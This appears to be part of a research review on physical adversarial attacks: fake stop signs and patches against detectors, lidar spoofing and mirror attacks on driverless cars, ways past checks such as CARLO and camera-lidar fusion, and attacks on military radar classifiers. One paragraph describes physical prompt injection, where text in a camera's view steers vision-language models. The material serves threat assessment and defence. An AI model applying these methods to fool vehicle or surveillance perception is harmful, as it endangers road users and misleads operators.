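Tricks that fooled classifiers did not always work on detectors. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reports that signs that had misled a classifier did not fool YOLO or Faster R-CNN, another common detector. The original attack depended on cropping each picture to the sign and resizing it. A detector has to draw its own box around the sign, and does so imprecisely, so the pattern reaches it at varying sizes and positions.

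Attackers can allow for this by adding sizes and positions to the range of views. *ShapeShifter* (2018) describes printed stop signs that Faster R-CNN detected as a person in 87% of the tested combinations of distance and angle. Signs meant to be detected as a sports ball succeeded in only 40%. Like the turtle, these signs were real objects given a wrong label that the attacker chose.

An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern that an attacker can add to almost any scene, so it does not depend on a particular object. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) credits Brown and colleagues with showing that such patterns reliably fool classifiers in the real world. They used the method of Athalye and colleagues. To make a patch for unknown surroundings, the attacker averages over many scenes as well as many views, and does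 not try to make the change hard to see, so the patch is usually conspicuous.

Eykholt and colleagues used this idea in what they call a creation attack. They computed a sticker that first raised the probability that a box contained an object, and then the probability that the object was a stop sign. They put several copies on a cupboard and an office wall, and filmed them from within 10 feet (3 metres). YOLO v2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. The researchers called these results preliminary and found that success depended heavily on the sticker's size, its surroundings and the movement of the camera. They also used a confidence threshold of 0.1 instead of the detector's default of 0.25, so some of these false detections might not have appeared at the default setting. Their better-known results are about hiding objects, such as a poster that made YOLO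 v2 miss a real stop sign in 72.5% of frames outdoors.

### Distance, angle and a change of detector

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, made a detector report false stop signs from much farther away. Their 60-centimetre square poster contains one pattern inside another. The centre fools the detector at close range, and the whole poster fools it from a distance. They filmed the poster with phones and ran the videos through YOLO v3, whose internals they knew. An angle of 0° means the camera faced the poster directly.

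| Conditions | Share of frames with a fabricated stop sign |
|---|---|
| Cloudy day, 5–10 m, all angles up to 60° | over 98% |
| Cloudy day, 10–15 m, angles up to 45° | over 70% |
| Cloudy day, 0°, up to 25 m | over 80% |
| From a car at 6 km/h, straight road | 63% |
| From a car at 6 km/h, turning at a crossroads | 81% |
| From a car at 30 km/h, straight road | 76% |
| From a car at 30 km/h, turning at a crossroads | 78% |

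On a sunny day, the poster worked well up to 15 metres, but glare quickly weakened it beyond that. Fabrication worked best at short distances and narrow angles, unlike the same team's hiding attack, which worked best at long distances and wide angles. Fabricating objects is harder when the sensor is distant, because the camera has to record the pattern in enough detail for the detector to respond to it. RAND's researchers later tested patches against overhead cameras, where this problem is much greater.

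The team also ran its outdoor videos through detectors it had not used to design the poster. Faster R-CNN reported the stop sign in 48.2% of frames, R-FCN in 47.4% and Mask R-CNN in 56.2%, but SSD in only 8.4%. The early transfer experiments had not settled whether a label chosen in advance would carry over to another model. Here it did in about half the frames on three of the four detectors. Indoors, only Faster R-CNN reported the stop sign that often.

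Mask R-CNN missed a real stop sign in only 9% of outdoor frames when Zhao and colleagues tried to hide it, yet it reported the fabricated sign in 56.2%. They suggest that training had made the model very sensitive to stop signs, which made a sign harder to hide and easier to fake. If they are right, a military detector tuned never to miss a launcher may be especially easy to fool with a false one.

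### What the rest of the system does with a detection

All of these rates count video frames, but a working system does not usually act on a single frame. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published hiding attacks on four car models from leading brands, without access to the cars' software. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute model, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. However, one attack worked every time on one function of one car.

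The team thinks that memory may be a major reason. Once these cars have detected a sign, they keep it in memory until they have passed it. A hiding attack therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, whereas a fabricated sign has to succeed only once. Suppose that an attack works with probability *p* at each of *n* independent moments. The chances of success are then

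hiding: *pⁿ*  fabricating: 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 10, hiding succeeds 0.1% of the time and fabricating 99.9%. Real frames are not independent, since a pattern that works in one frame will probably work in the next, but the researchers' own, more detailed model also gives gaps of more than 90 percentage points. This advantage has been calculated but not measured, because the researchers did not test fabricated signs on the cars.

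If a warning system instead raised an alarm only after ten detections in a row, the chance of fabricating a threat in this example would fall to 0.1%, but a single missed frame would delay a real alarm.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on fabricated objects comes mostly from research on driverless cars. Attackers can make a laser scanner report a false obstacle by firing light at it, but camera systems have received much less attention. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) lists only one earlier method for making cameras report absent objects in three dimensions. Its own method uses 2-by-4-metre posters that lie on the road and resemble its surface. The researchers digitally inserted the posters into recorded driving scenes, 7 to 10 metres from the car, and ran 2,000 trials for each of six detector versions. The detectors reported a vehicle within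 2 metres of the poster in 37% to 63% of trials, compared with 1.2% to 1.5% without a poster. When only vehicles reported within half a metre counted, the rates fell to between 8% and 29%. The researchers also report successful attacks with printed posters.

An ordinary picture of a vehicle, used as a simple decoy in place of the computed pattern, succeeded in 6% to 45% of trials. On the detector where the picture did best, it succeeded in 45.1% of trials and the computed pattern in 49.1%, so optimisation added only four percentage points.

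In *SABER* (2025), another team tested a physical object against the same kind of detector. A plain grey cylinder beside a parked car had no effect, but when the cylinder was covered in a computed pattern, the detector reported a second car that was not there. The paper presents this as a proof of concept, not as a measured success rate.

Most physical tests still try to hide people or objects from detectors. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that printed patches hid people from detectors, with 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) compares published attacks, including a 40-centimetre patch, worn or held over the torso, that cut YOLO v2's average precision for people from 100% to 25.5%. Some new papers also rely on old models.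 In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), researchers printed patches on a machine costing about $35,000 and filmed them from half a metre away. They measured how much the patches lowered the confidence of Faster R-CNN (released in 2015) and YOLO v3 (2018) in real objects.

Vision-language models are a newer target. *PhysPatch* (2025) tests patches against models of this kind that interpret the road for driverless cars. In a digital test on 100 images, with "stop sign" as the chosen false content, the patches beat an earlier method on every model. The researchers also printed patches and photographed them in ten real scenes. The choice of a stop sign as the false content makes this the closest of the vision-language tests to fabrication.

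Other experiments measured different kinds of error. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) reports that shining a triangle of light on a real scene made models perform worse in general, but did not make them report any particular absent object. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested ten models with prompt injection, in which an attacker slips a model instructions that it follows as if they came from its user. The instructions were part of the scene in front of the camera. This attack needs no faint patterns because it exploits the model's ability to read.

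Much of the research on these models uses only digital tests. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) acknowledges that its tests were mainly digital and did not fully account for lighting, camera angle or sensor noise. The attack also needs repeated queries to the target, and two of the models it fooled, BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5, were released in 2023. The results are weak evidence of how a current model would respond to a printed patch.

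### Would anyone bother?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues object that researchers rarely ask whether a real attacker would choose such methods. They mainly criticise well over fifty papers on defence, most of which assume that the attacker is given a random image and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would be limited in this way and found none. Someone who wants driverless cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light.

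Part of this criticism does not apply to patches, because they do not have to be invisible. But the argument about effort does, and Gilmer and colleagues make it against the printed stop signs that fooled classifiers. They also point out that an attack may fail because it attracts attention. For example, if a driver alters a licence plate so that a camera misreads it, a person will look at the picture.

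An attacker can hide a sign by knocking it over, but fabricating a threat is harder because it means adding something to the scene. A decoy is a simpler alternative to an adversarial object. Tests by Wang, He and colleagues with pictures of vehicles suggest that a decoy can fool some detectors almost as well. A decoy also requires no access to the model, and a good one fools an analyst who checks the image. The objection that attackers have simpler options is therefore strong for fabricated threats too, except where a decoy is impractical or where people near the object must not notice anything odd.

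Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of both this paper and the panda paper, uses the paper to record his disagreement with part of its argument. His colleagues hold that a defence which causes more mistakes on ordinary images makes a system less secure, because an attacker can submit ordinary images until the system gets one wrong. Goodfellow replies that the number of possible errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them, and use them against many models. How much accuracy to give up for protection then depends on how often attackers are present. In an example the paper reproduces, one hardened model is the better choice only if attackers use the expected method at least 7.1% of the time. A missile-warning satellite would almost never be attacked that often, but the calculation treats all errors as equally serious, even though one of the satellite's errors could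 start a war.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends that anyone who proposes a defence state the assumed attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because otherwise nobody can disprove the claim that the defence works. The assumed attacker in the turtle experiment wanted one particular label, knew the whole model, and controlled the colour of every point on the object. A hostile state might have the same goal and the same control over an object's colours, but knowing the whole model is much harder when the military system is secret.

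In an opinion piece for IEEE Spectrum, the philosopher David Danks grants that these attacks take considerable effort and may be rare in everyday life. Military systems, however, face opponents with "the time, energy, and ability" to carry out such attacks, and armed forces especially want to use AI in areas the enemy controls, where the enemy can arrange the scene. This shows that a state could mount such an attack, but not that it would prefer one to a decoy.

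Danks also questions whether a person would be there to notice the turtle. Intelligence and surveillance systems collect far more data than people can examine, and some process it on the sensor and pass on only what looks unusual. By the time an analyst receives the alert, the original image may no longer exist.

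## False obstacles in driverless cars: injected signals and second sensors

Some of the best public evidence on faking objects in sensors other than cameras comes from research on driverless cars. Many of these cars carry a lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to surrounding objects by timing the reflected light. Researchers can buy the same scanners, download similar detection models and publish their success rates, none of which is easy with a military sensor. The experiments are also relevant to radar, which measures distance by timing radio echoes.

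### How a false point enters the data

The scanner fires a short infrared pulse in a known direction and times the reflection. If the reflection arrives after a time *t*, the object is at a distance

*d* = *c* · *t* / 2,

where *c* is the speed of light. The division by 2 allows for the pulse travelling out and back, so a reflection after 100 nanoseconds means 15 metres. The scanner repeats this in thousands of directions and turns each reflection into a point. A detection model then searches the resulting point cloud for cars and people.

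An attacker can fire laser pulses at the scanner that resemble its own, and the scanner records them as reflections. A pulse that arrives 10 nanoseconds later puts the false point 1.5 metres farther away. To control where the false points appear, the attacker has to predict when and in which direction the scanner will fire. This was possible with early scanners because they fired in a fixed sequence.

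In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) tested whether false points could make a car's software report an obstacle. They produced about 100 false points indoors, about 60 of them reliably, using a Velodyne VLP-16, a common scanner at the time. They then merged these points with a 30-second recording of California streets and ran the result through Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu.

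The team first replayed recorded patterns, placed them in 100 different directions and tried 100 random shapes, but none of these made Apollo report an obstacle. The false points covered only 8° of the scanner's horizontal view, much less than a nearby car does.

The researchers then used their full knowledge of the model to choose the position and height of the cluster. An ordinary gradient search often got stuck, so they started it from many positions. With 60 points, they made Apollo report an obstacle a few metres ahead in about 75% of the scans. Any type of obstacle would have counted as a success, but Apollo classified every false obstacle as a vehicle.

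Some of the points in the false vehicle were real reflections from the road. Apollo converted the point cloud into an overhead grid, which discarded much of the height information, so it grouped these reflections with the false points. In one case, 20 false points became an obstacle containing 283 points.

In Apollo's simulator, the false obstacle made a car brake from 43 km/h to a standstill within a second. Another kept a car waiting after the traffic light had turned green. But the simulator has no model of vehicle physics and only carries out what the software plans. The study used real laser hardware with a recorded road scene.

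### Why a few points can pass for a car

A real car that close returns about 2,000 points and covers about 15° of the view. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, investigated why 60 points over 8° were enough to fake one. They built 20 optimised patterns that fooled a later version, Apollo 5.0, but none fooled either of two other models, PointPillars and PointRCNN, so the team looked for a weakness that all three models shared.

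A useful detector has to recognise cars that return very few points because they are far away or partly hidden by another vehicle. The researchers took the points of 100 partly hidden cars from real scans and moved them to a spot 5 to 8 metres ahead, with nothing in front of them. All three models still reported every car, with almost the same confidence. They did the same for 100 cars moved there from more than 30 metres away. One cluster of only 38 points fooled all three models.

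The models had learned that a sparse cluster can be a car, but not that a car plausibly looks this sparse only when it is distant or partly hidden. In the training data, such a cluster was good evidence of a car. Sun and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often as two of the models became better at detecting real cars during training.

This shared weakness allowed a black-box attack. The researchers copied or simulated the points of a partly hidden car and inserted them into recorded scans. The attack succeeded over 80% of the time on every model when it used more than 60 points. Only two of the point patterns came from controlled hardware tests, and these succeeded in 75% to 98% of cases, depending on the model, when inserted into the same recordings.

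Training on such false cars helped only a little. The attack's success rate fell from 83.6% to 70.1% on PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% on PointRCNN, while both models became more than 10% worse at detecting the real cars that were hardest to see.

### Checking whether the laser passes through the car

A solid car blocks the laser, so few points should appear behind it. A false car blocks nothing, and the scanner still records the road and buildings behind it. Sun and colleagues built a check called CARLO on this difference. For each reported car, it considers all the directions in which the car should block the view and calculates

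*g* = points behind the car / all points in those directions.

Suppose 2,000 pulses go towards a reported car 7 metres away. If the car is real, perhaps 60 of them pass through windows or around edges and reach something behind it, so *g* is 0.03. If the car consists of 60 false points, the other 1,940 pulses reach the background and *g* is 0.97. CARLO rejects cars with a very high *g* and accepts those with a very low *g*. In between, it uses a slower test that measures how much of the supposed car's volume is empty.

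The check cut the attack's average success rate to 5.5%. At least 99.5% of the cars it rejected were false, and the few real cars it rejected were all at least 40 metres away. It also removed some ordinary false alarms, such as a flower bed that a model had reported as a vehicle. A redesigned model reduced the success rate further, to 2.3%, but was slightly less accurate on real cars. This model learned from the scanner's own view of the scene, in which gaps and obstructions are easier to detect.

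Sun and colleagues also attacked both defences with full knowledge of how they worked, but the attacks failed. They concede that other researchers might find better attacks. They also expected the defences to fail if an attacker could inject about 1,500 points, because a model could then no longer tell the false car from a real one. They argue that the car should brake anyway in that case.

An attacker can get past CARLO with fewer points by placing the false car farther away. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, found that an attack with the false car 30 metres away worked almost as well with CARLO as without it. The number of pulses that reach an object falls with the square of its distance, so in the example above, a car at 30 metres intercepts about 109 pulses instead of 2,000. Sixty false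 points then fill more than half of those directions, and *g* drops from 0.97 to 0.45. An attacker with 200 points could fill all of them. The attacker can then move the false car closer over several scans, so that the software is already tracking it by the time it is close enough for the check to work.

Hallyburton and colleagues also showed that an attacker could use CARLO, a defence against false positives, to hide real cars. They placed false points behind a real car, which made it look as if the laser had passed through, so CARLO rejected the car as a false detection. With 200 randomly placed points, this hid over 40% of cars at 50 metres.

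### Newer scanners

Until 2023, research on false objects relied almost entirely on the VLP-16 scanner and assumed that an attacker could inject at most about 200 points. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023), Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues used better optics and electronics to inject more than 6,000 points into the VLP-16 and form recognisable shapes of a car and a person. They could not control the shape of a false object on any of the other scanners they tested for this.

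A dense false car of this kind is a decoy, like the heated inflatable tank described earlier, and does not exploit the models' tolerance of sparse clusters. The 60-point car does exploit it, which makes it more like the painted shed. Checks for missing points, such as CARLO, are much less useful against a dense false car.

Newer scanners vary their firing times at random or give their pulses a "fingerprint" that distinguishes their own reflections from other signals. Manufacturers added these features mainly to stop nearby scanners from interfering with one another, but the features also prevent an attacker from predicting the next pulse. Sato and colleagues could therefore only fire pulses rapidly at these scanners and count the resulting false points.

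| Scanner (year) | Feature that hinders the attacker | False points | Could the attacker choose a shape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 (2016) | None | 6,523 | Yes |
| VLP-32c (2017) | Fires two lasers at once | 9,711 | No |
| OS1-32 (2019) | Random timing | 28 | No |
| Realsense L515 (2019) | Random timing | 321 | No |
| Horizon (2020) | Random timing | 19,182 | No |
| XT32 (2020) | Pulse fingerprint | 113 | No |
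| Helios 5515 (2021) | Random timing | 3,203 | No |

The number of false points alone is a poor measure of the danger. The Horizon recorded three times as many as the VLP-16, but they were scattered at random distances. False points on the older VLP-32c were also hard to control, because each false pulse created two points at the same distance.

On newer laser scanners, hiding a real object takes much less control than creating a false one, because the attacker only has to scatter points, not arrange them in an orderly pattern. If rapid pulses move the points of a real car to random distances, its shape disappears from the scan. Sato and colleagues removed more than 5,000 points from an area of 10 by 10 metres, enough to hide five cars, without having to predict the scanner's timing. For road signs, by contrast, fabrication looked easier than hiding because of the cars' memory.

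In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues published tests on moving cars in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. They report that earlier physical tests had used stationary targets or speeds of at most 5 km/h. Their equipment tracked a car driving at 60 km/h from 110 metres away. Their attack to hide an obstacle succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres from it, roughly the car's braking distance. They also injected at least 1,000 false points at 60 km/h, but tested fabricating obstacles only as a threat to cars that still use older scanners.

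Sato and colleagues then attacked a vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system. Creating false objects and hiding real ones both led to dangerous driving, and in one hiding test the vehicle crashed into a mock parked car. However, conditions were far from ordinary traffic. According to their project page, they ran the hiding test at 5 km/h, at night, on a private road.

In the same study, a hiding attack that concentrated its pulses at the right moments removed at least 96% of the points within its field, even from scanners with pulse fingerprints. The fingerprint seems to be a simple interval between two pulses, which rapid firing can match by chance. Manufacturers cannot easily make it more complex, because that would require extra pulses, which need more laser power and could harm people's eyes.

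Other attacks don't use a laser. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) uses mirrors to create phantom obstacles or hide real ones. A mirror deflects the scanner's pulse, and the scanner plots whatever the pulse hits as if it lay straight ahead, behind the mirror. The returning light is the scanner's own, so its timing and fingerprint should be correct. The mirrors disrupted object detection in Autoware, but the tests of dangerous driving were run in a simulator. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses electromagnetic interference to change the scanner's output.

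Some recent work still assumes that the scanner is predictable. *ATLAS* (2026), a collection of simulated attacks for testing detection models, describes a roadside attacker who injects thousands of points per scan using only public information about the scanner's firing pattern. That matches what Sato and colleagues achieved on the VLP-16. On scanners with random timing, the public pattern would not be enough to inject points in the shape of a car.

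### Does a camera expose the false car?

Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one judgement. RAND's researchers recommend it for military surveillance. It also seems an obvious defence against a false car made of laser points, since a camera pointed at the same spot records an empty road.

Hallyburton and colleagues tested this with four models that combine camera images and laser points. They added up to 200 false points to recorded scans and left the camera images unchanged. On three of the models, the attack generally succeeded less than 5% of the time. The fourth, EPNET, remained vulnerable. The researchers attribute this to its many false alarms, which made up nearly 40% of the objects it reported even without an attack.

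The same team then found an attack that can succeed despite the camera. A camera image shows an object's direction but does not directly measure its distance. If the attacker puts false points in line with a real car, but nearer or farther away, the image still contains a car in the right direction. The team calls this a frustum attack, after the pyramid-shaped space that a rectangle in a camera image covers in three dimensions.

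In one example, a real car 25 metres away returned 238 points. The team added 20 randomly scattered points 7 metres behind it, and the fusion model reported the car at the false position. The attack caused a false positive there and a false negative at the car's real position, because the model allowed only one object for each car in the image. Moving the reported car closer could cause emergency braking, and moving it farther away could cause a collision with the real one.

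The team simulated more than 75 million variations on recorded street scenes. On every model tested, at least one variation fabricated a second position for nearly every real car 15 to 40 metres away. At 35 metres, at least one variation also hid the real car in about half the cases on every model except EPNET. These figures overstate what an attacker could expect on the road, because they count a car as vulnerable if any combination of distance and number of points worked, and a roadside attacker cannot try every combination on a passing car.

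Hallyburton and colleagues also tested the hardware on a VLP-16 by placing the laser behind a parked car. They moved the false points steadily towards and away from it, but did not fully demonstrate the attack with both the laser and the target car moving. The attack needs a real object in the right direction, so it cannot make a false car appear on an empty road.

An attacker could also target both sensors at once. Hallyburton and colleagues cite earlier work that optimised the shape and surface of a physical object to fool both a camera and a laser scanner. That attack hid a real object rather than creating a false one, and it required full access to the model or a close copy.

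### "Both" and "either"

How much a second sensor helps depends on the rule for combining the two. A system can report an object only if both sensors detect it, or it can report the object if either one does. Suppose that the sensors have false-alarm rates *a* and *b*, miss real objects at rates *m* and *n*, and make their errors independently:

| Rule | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
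| Both must agree | *ab* | *m* + *n* − *mn* |
| Either is enough | *a* + *b* − *ab* | *mn* |

The "both" rule lowers false positives and raises false negatives, and the "either" rule does the opposite. The next table uses invented error rates for a camera and a laser scanner. Each has a false-alarm rate of 1% and misses 5% of real cars. The attacker can affect only the scanner, and succeeds in 80% of attempts to fake a car and 96% of attempts to hide one. These are roughly the success rates that Sun and Sato reported, in very different tests.

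| Situation | Error | Scanner alone | Both must agree | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, empty road | False positive | 1% | 0.01% | 2% |
| No attack, real car | False negative | 5% | 9.8% | 0.3% |
| False car on an empty road | False positive | 80% | 0.8% | 80.2% |
| False car in line with a real one | False positive | 80% | 76% | 80.2% |
| Real car hidden from the scanner | False negative | 96% | 96.2% | 4.8% |

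On an empty road, the "both" rule makes the false car a hundred times less likely to appear, while the "either" rule gives no protection because fooling one sensor is enough. When the attack hides a real car, the "either" rule works better because the camera can still reveal the car. Under the "both" rule, the system misses the car if the scanner alone fails. A claim that fusion defeats sensor attacks is therefore incomplete without the rule used and the kind of error.

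The frustum attack breaks the assumption of independent errors. Under the "both" rule, the chance of a false report is

P(scanner is fooled) × P(camera agrees, given that the scanner is fooled).

On an empty road, the camera mistakenly confirms the false points 1% of the time. When the false points are in line with a real car, the camera correctly detects that car 95% of the time, and the system treats this as confirmation of the false points. The detection confirms only their direction, but the attacker falsified their distance.

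Nuclear warning follows a rule called dual phenomenology, which requires two types of sensor that rely on different physics to confirm a missile attack. A camera and a laser scanner also rely on different physics, but that did not stop the frustum attack. To stop such an attack, the second sensor has to measure the property that the attacker has falsified, and the system has to use that measurement to reject the first sensor's report.

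Few driving systems strictly apply either rule. Some learn how much weight to give each sensor and may end up relying mostly on one, which can leave a car with two sensors almost as vulnerable as a car with one. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on driverless cars, describes how an object hidden from the laser scanner is missing from the car's final list of obstacles when the system relies mostly on the scanner.

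Cao and colleagues caution that fusion works as a defence only if most of the sensors are working correctly. If there are only two and they disagree, the car cannot tell which is wrong. Suppose the car in the example has a third sensor with the same error rates and reports an object when at least two sensors detect it. Without an attack, it has a false-alarm rate of 0.03% and misses 0.7% of real cars, both lower than for a single sensor. An attacker who controls the laser scanner can fake a car on an empty road 1.6% of the time and hide a real car 9.4% of the time. These figures again assume independent errors. A third sensor that also measured only direction would do little against a false distance.

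## Military vehicles in radar and infrared images

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) uses reflected microwaves to build images from an aircraft or satellite. It works at night and through cloud and smoke, and armed forces can use it to find and identify vehicles. Researchers have published many attacks on the classifiers that identify vehicles in SAR images, but the attacks exist only as altered data or simulations. Most also aim for any wrong label rather than a specific one, so they are more relevant to hiding a tank than to making a false one appear.

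### How echoes become a picture

The radar sends out identical pulses as it flies and records their echoes. The delay of an echo gives the distance to whatever reflected it. Direction is harder to measure because the beam from a small antenna is wide. At 9.6 GHz, a one-metre antenna would blur together objects within about 150 metres of each other at a distance of five kilometres. SAR avoids this by combining the echoes from many points on the flight path, as if they had all reached one very long antenna. The distance to an object changes slightly from one point to the next, and a computer uses the pattern of these changes to locate the object.

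The smallest details that the radar can separate measure

*c* / (2*B*) along the line of sight and *c* / (4*f* · sin(*φ*/2)) across it,

where *c* is the speed of light, *B* the width of the frequency band in each pulse, *f* its central frequency, and *φ* the angle through which the radar views the scene as it flies past. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, simulate a radar with a band of 0.59 GHz and an angle of 2.9°. The formulas then give about 25 and 31 centimetres. At five kilometres, the aircraft has to fly about 250 metres to cover that angle.

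A tank seven metres long would therefore span more than twenty pixels. That might be enough to recognise it in a photograph, but a radar image looks very different. A flat metal surface tilted away from the radar reflects the pulse elsewhere and appears black, while an inside corner sends it straight back and appears very bright. The vehicle shows up as a group of bright spots, mostly on the side facing the radar, with a dark shadow behind it and grainy noise, called speckle, all around. The spots move when the vehicle turns.

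Few people can identify a vehicle in a radar image, and the number of images is growing. One company, ICEYE, had 48 radar satellites in operation by June 2025 (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025, *SAIPAS*). When there are many images and little time, classifiers have to identify the vehicles. Lemeire and colleagues point out that this helps an attacker, because the other side probably relies on an algorithm and there is less need to hide the attack from people.

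### The MSTAR images

Almost all of this research uses one public collection of radar images, MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which DARPA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory produced in the 1990s. It covers ten types of vehicle: two tanks, four armoured carriers and scout cars, a self-propelled gun, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer. In the standard test, a classifier learns from 2,747 images taken with the radar pointed 17° below horizontal, then identifies the vehicles in 2,425 images taken at 15°.

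The standard test for classifying vehicles in radar images is relatively easy. Each image is a small square with a single vehicle near its centre, so the classifier doesn't have to locate it. Each class contains images of only one vehicle, which stood in one place while the radar recorded it from every side. The test images therefore show the same vehicle on the same ground as the training images, but from a slightly lower angle. Peng and colleagues trained eight networks, which classified 96% to 98% of the vehicles correctly.

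Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* that networks learn to use each vehicle's background as a clue to its class. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) lists earlier tests of how strong this clue is. A network trained only on the backgrounds was right more than 40% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing among ten classes. Removing the background cut another classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%, almost as far as masking the vehicle, which cut it to 27%. When researchers swapped the backgrounds of the test images, accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%.

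So a change of ground can make such a classifier get about half of the vehicles wrong, even without an attacker. The success rates of attacks on MSTAR models may therefore partly reflect the weakness of models trained on ten parked vehicles. A military model trained on much more varied data might be harder to fool, but these experiments can't show whether it would be.

### Attacks on pixels

Early attacks on radar classifiers reused methods that had worked on photographs. Peng and colleagues compared several of these methods on 1,000 MSTAR images that all eight networks had labelled correctly. They also tested their own attack, which adds the simulated echoes of up to three extra objects. In the table, an attack succeeds if the network chooses any wrong class. The median filter, a common way to clean up images, replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. "Transfer" is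 the average success rate on networks other than the one used to build the attack.

| Attack | Permitted change | Success | Success after a median filter | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | All pixels, by less than 1.5 levels out of 255 | 46.3% | 9.7% | 1.3% |
| Iterated gradient (PGD) | The same | 53.8% | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Sparse version of PGD | About 1.3% of the pixels, by any amount | 80.4% | 0.2% | 44.3% |
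| Speckle attack | Total change about as large as that from three simulated objects | 85.6% | 77.0% | 38.3% |
| Simulated echoes | Three extra objects, none brighter than the vehicle | 87.2% | 62.7% | 25.7% |

The effect of small changes varied widely between networks. The iterated attack succeeded every time on MobileNetV2, a compact network for photographs, but only 5.3% of the time on AConvNet, a network designed for radar images. An attacker who didn't know which network the other side used could not have predicted whether the attack would work.

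Most of the pixel attacks also stopped working after the filter was applied. The speckle attack still worked because its changes are concentrated and resemble the grain already in the image. A designer who relied on filtering would therefore stop most of the attacks developed for photographs but miss one designed for radar.

*SRAW-Attack* (2026) notes that radar images contain little information compared with photographs, so an effective change usually has to be visible. Its own method bends the image slightly instead of adding noise, and the paper reports higher success with less visible changes. The panda example, with its invisible speckle, is thus a poor guide to attacks on radar images. Lemeire and colleagues would reply that visibility matters less when nobody can read the image anyway, but an analyst who cannot name the vehicle may still notice that something is odd.

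Newer work extends these attacks to other models and data. *MAS-PD* adapts them to vision transformers, which split an image into patches and learn which patches to compare. *General Sparse Adversarial Attack Method for SAR Images Based on Keypoints* adds tests on ATRNet-STAR, a more recent collection of vehicle images. But the five networks that Lemeire and colleagues attacked date from 2012 to 2018. Radar researchers now also have SARATR-X, which was trained on about 180,000 radar images before any training for a particular task. Success against an older network is weak evidence that an attack would work on SARATR-X.

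### Why an echo is not a pixel

An attacker who changes pixels needs access to the radar's computer, because the image does not exist until the computer has processed the echoes. Someone on the ground is much more limited and can only change what the radar receives. The central part of an MSTAR image, which many classifiers use, has 7,744 pixels, and a pixel attack can set each one separately. Peng and colleagues model an extra object with seven properties, such as position, length and brightness, which determine its entire contribution to the image. The attacker also cannot choose how the object's echo spreads over neighbouring pixels, because the radar determines that pattern.

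The difference also matters for defence. Peng and colleagues used adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples so that it resists them, to produce two versions of AConvNet. One was trained on simulated echoes and the other on pixel changes.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained on echoes | Trained on pixel changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.1% correct | 97.4% | 96.5% |
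| One extra object | 39.6% | 80.8% | 39.3% |
| Three extra objects | 8.1% | 46.3% | 10.9% |
| Pixel attack | 41.9% | 13.4% | 86.5% |

Each version of the network resisted the attack it had trained on. Training on pixel changes gave almost no protection against extra objects, and training on extra objects left the network more vulnerable to pixel changes than before. A buyer told that a radar classifier has passed tests against adversarial examples therefore needs to know which attacks the tests used.

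Some of the objects that Peng and colleagues simulated could not have worked on the ground. Their search could place objects in the vehicle's shadow, where a real object would return almost no echo because hardly any of the radar's signal arrives there. *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2023), a study with the US Army's research laboratory, allowed extra objects only on the vehicle itself. In simulations with 100 images and nine classifiers, its method succeeded more often than the earlier one did under the same restriction.

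Both teams also simplify how echoes combine. They add the brightness of the simulated object to that of the recorded image, which ignores that real echoes combine as waves before the computer turns them into brightness. Two equally strong echoes in one pixel can produce a signal twice as strong or cancel out, depending on whether their crests coincide. At 9.6 GHz the wavelength is about 3 centimetres, so moving an object 8 millimetres towards the radar can change the result from doubling to cancellation, or the reverse.

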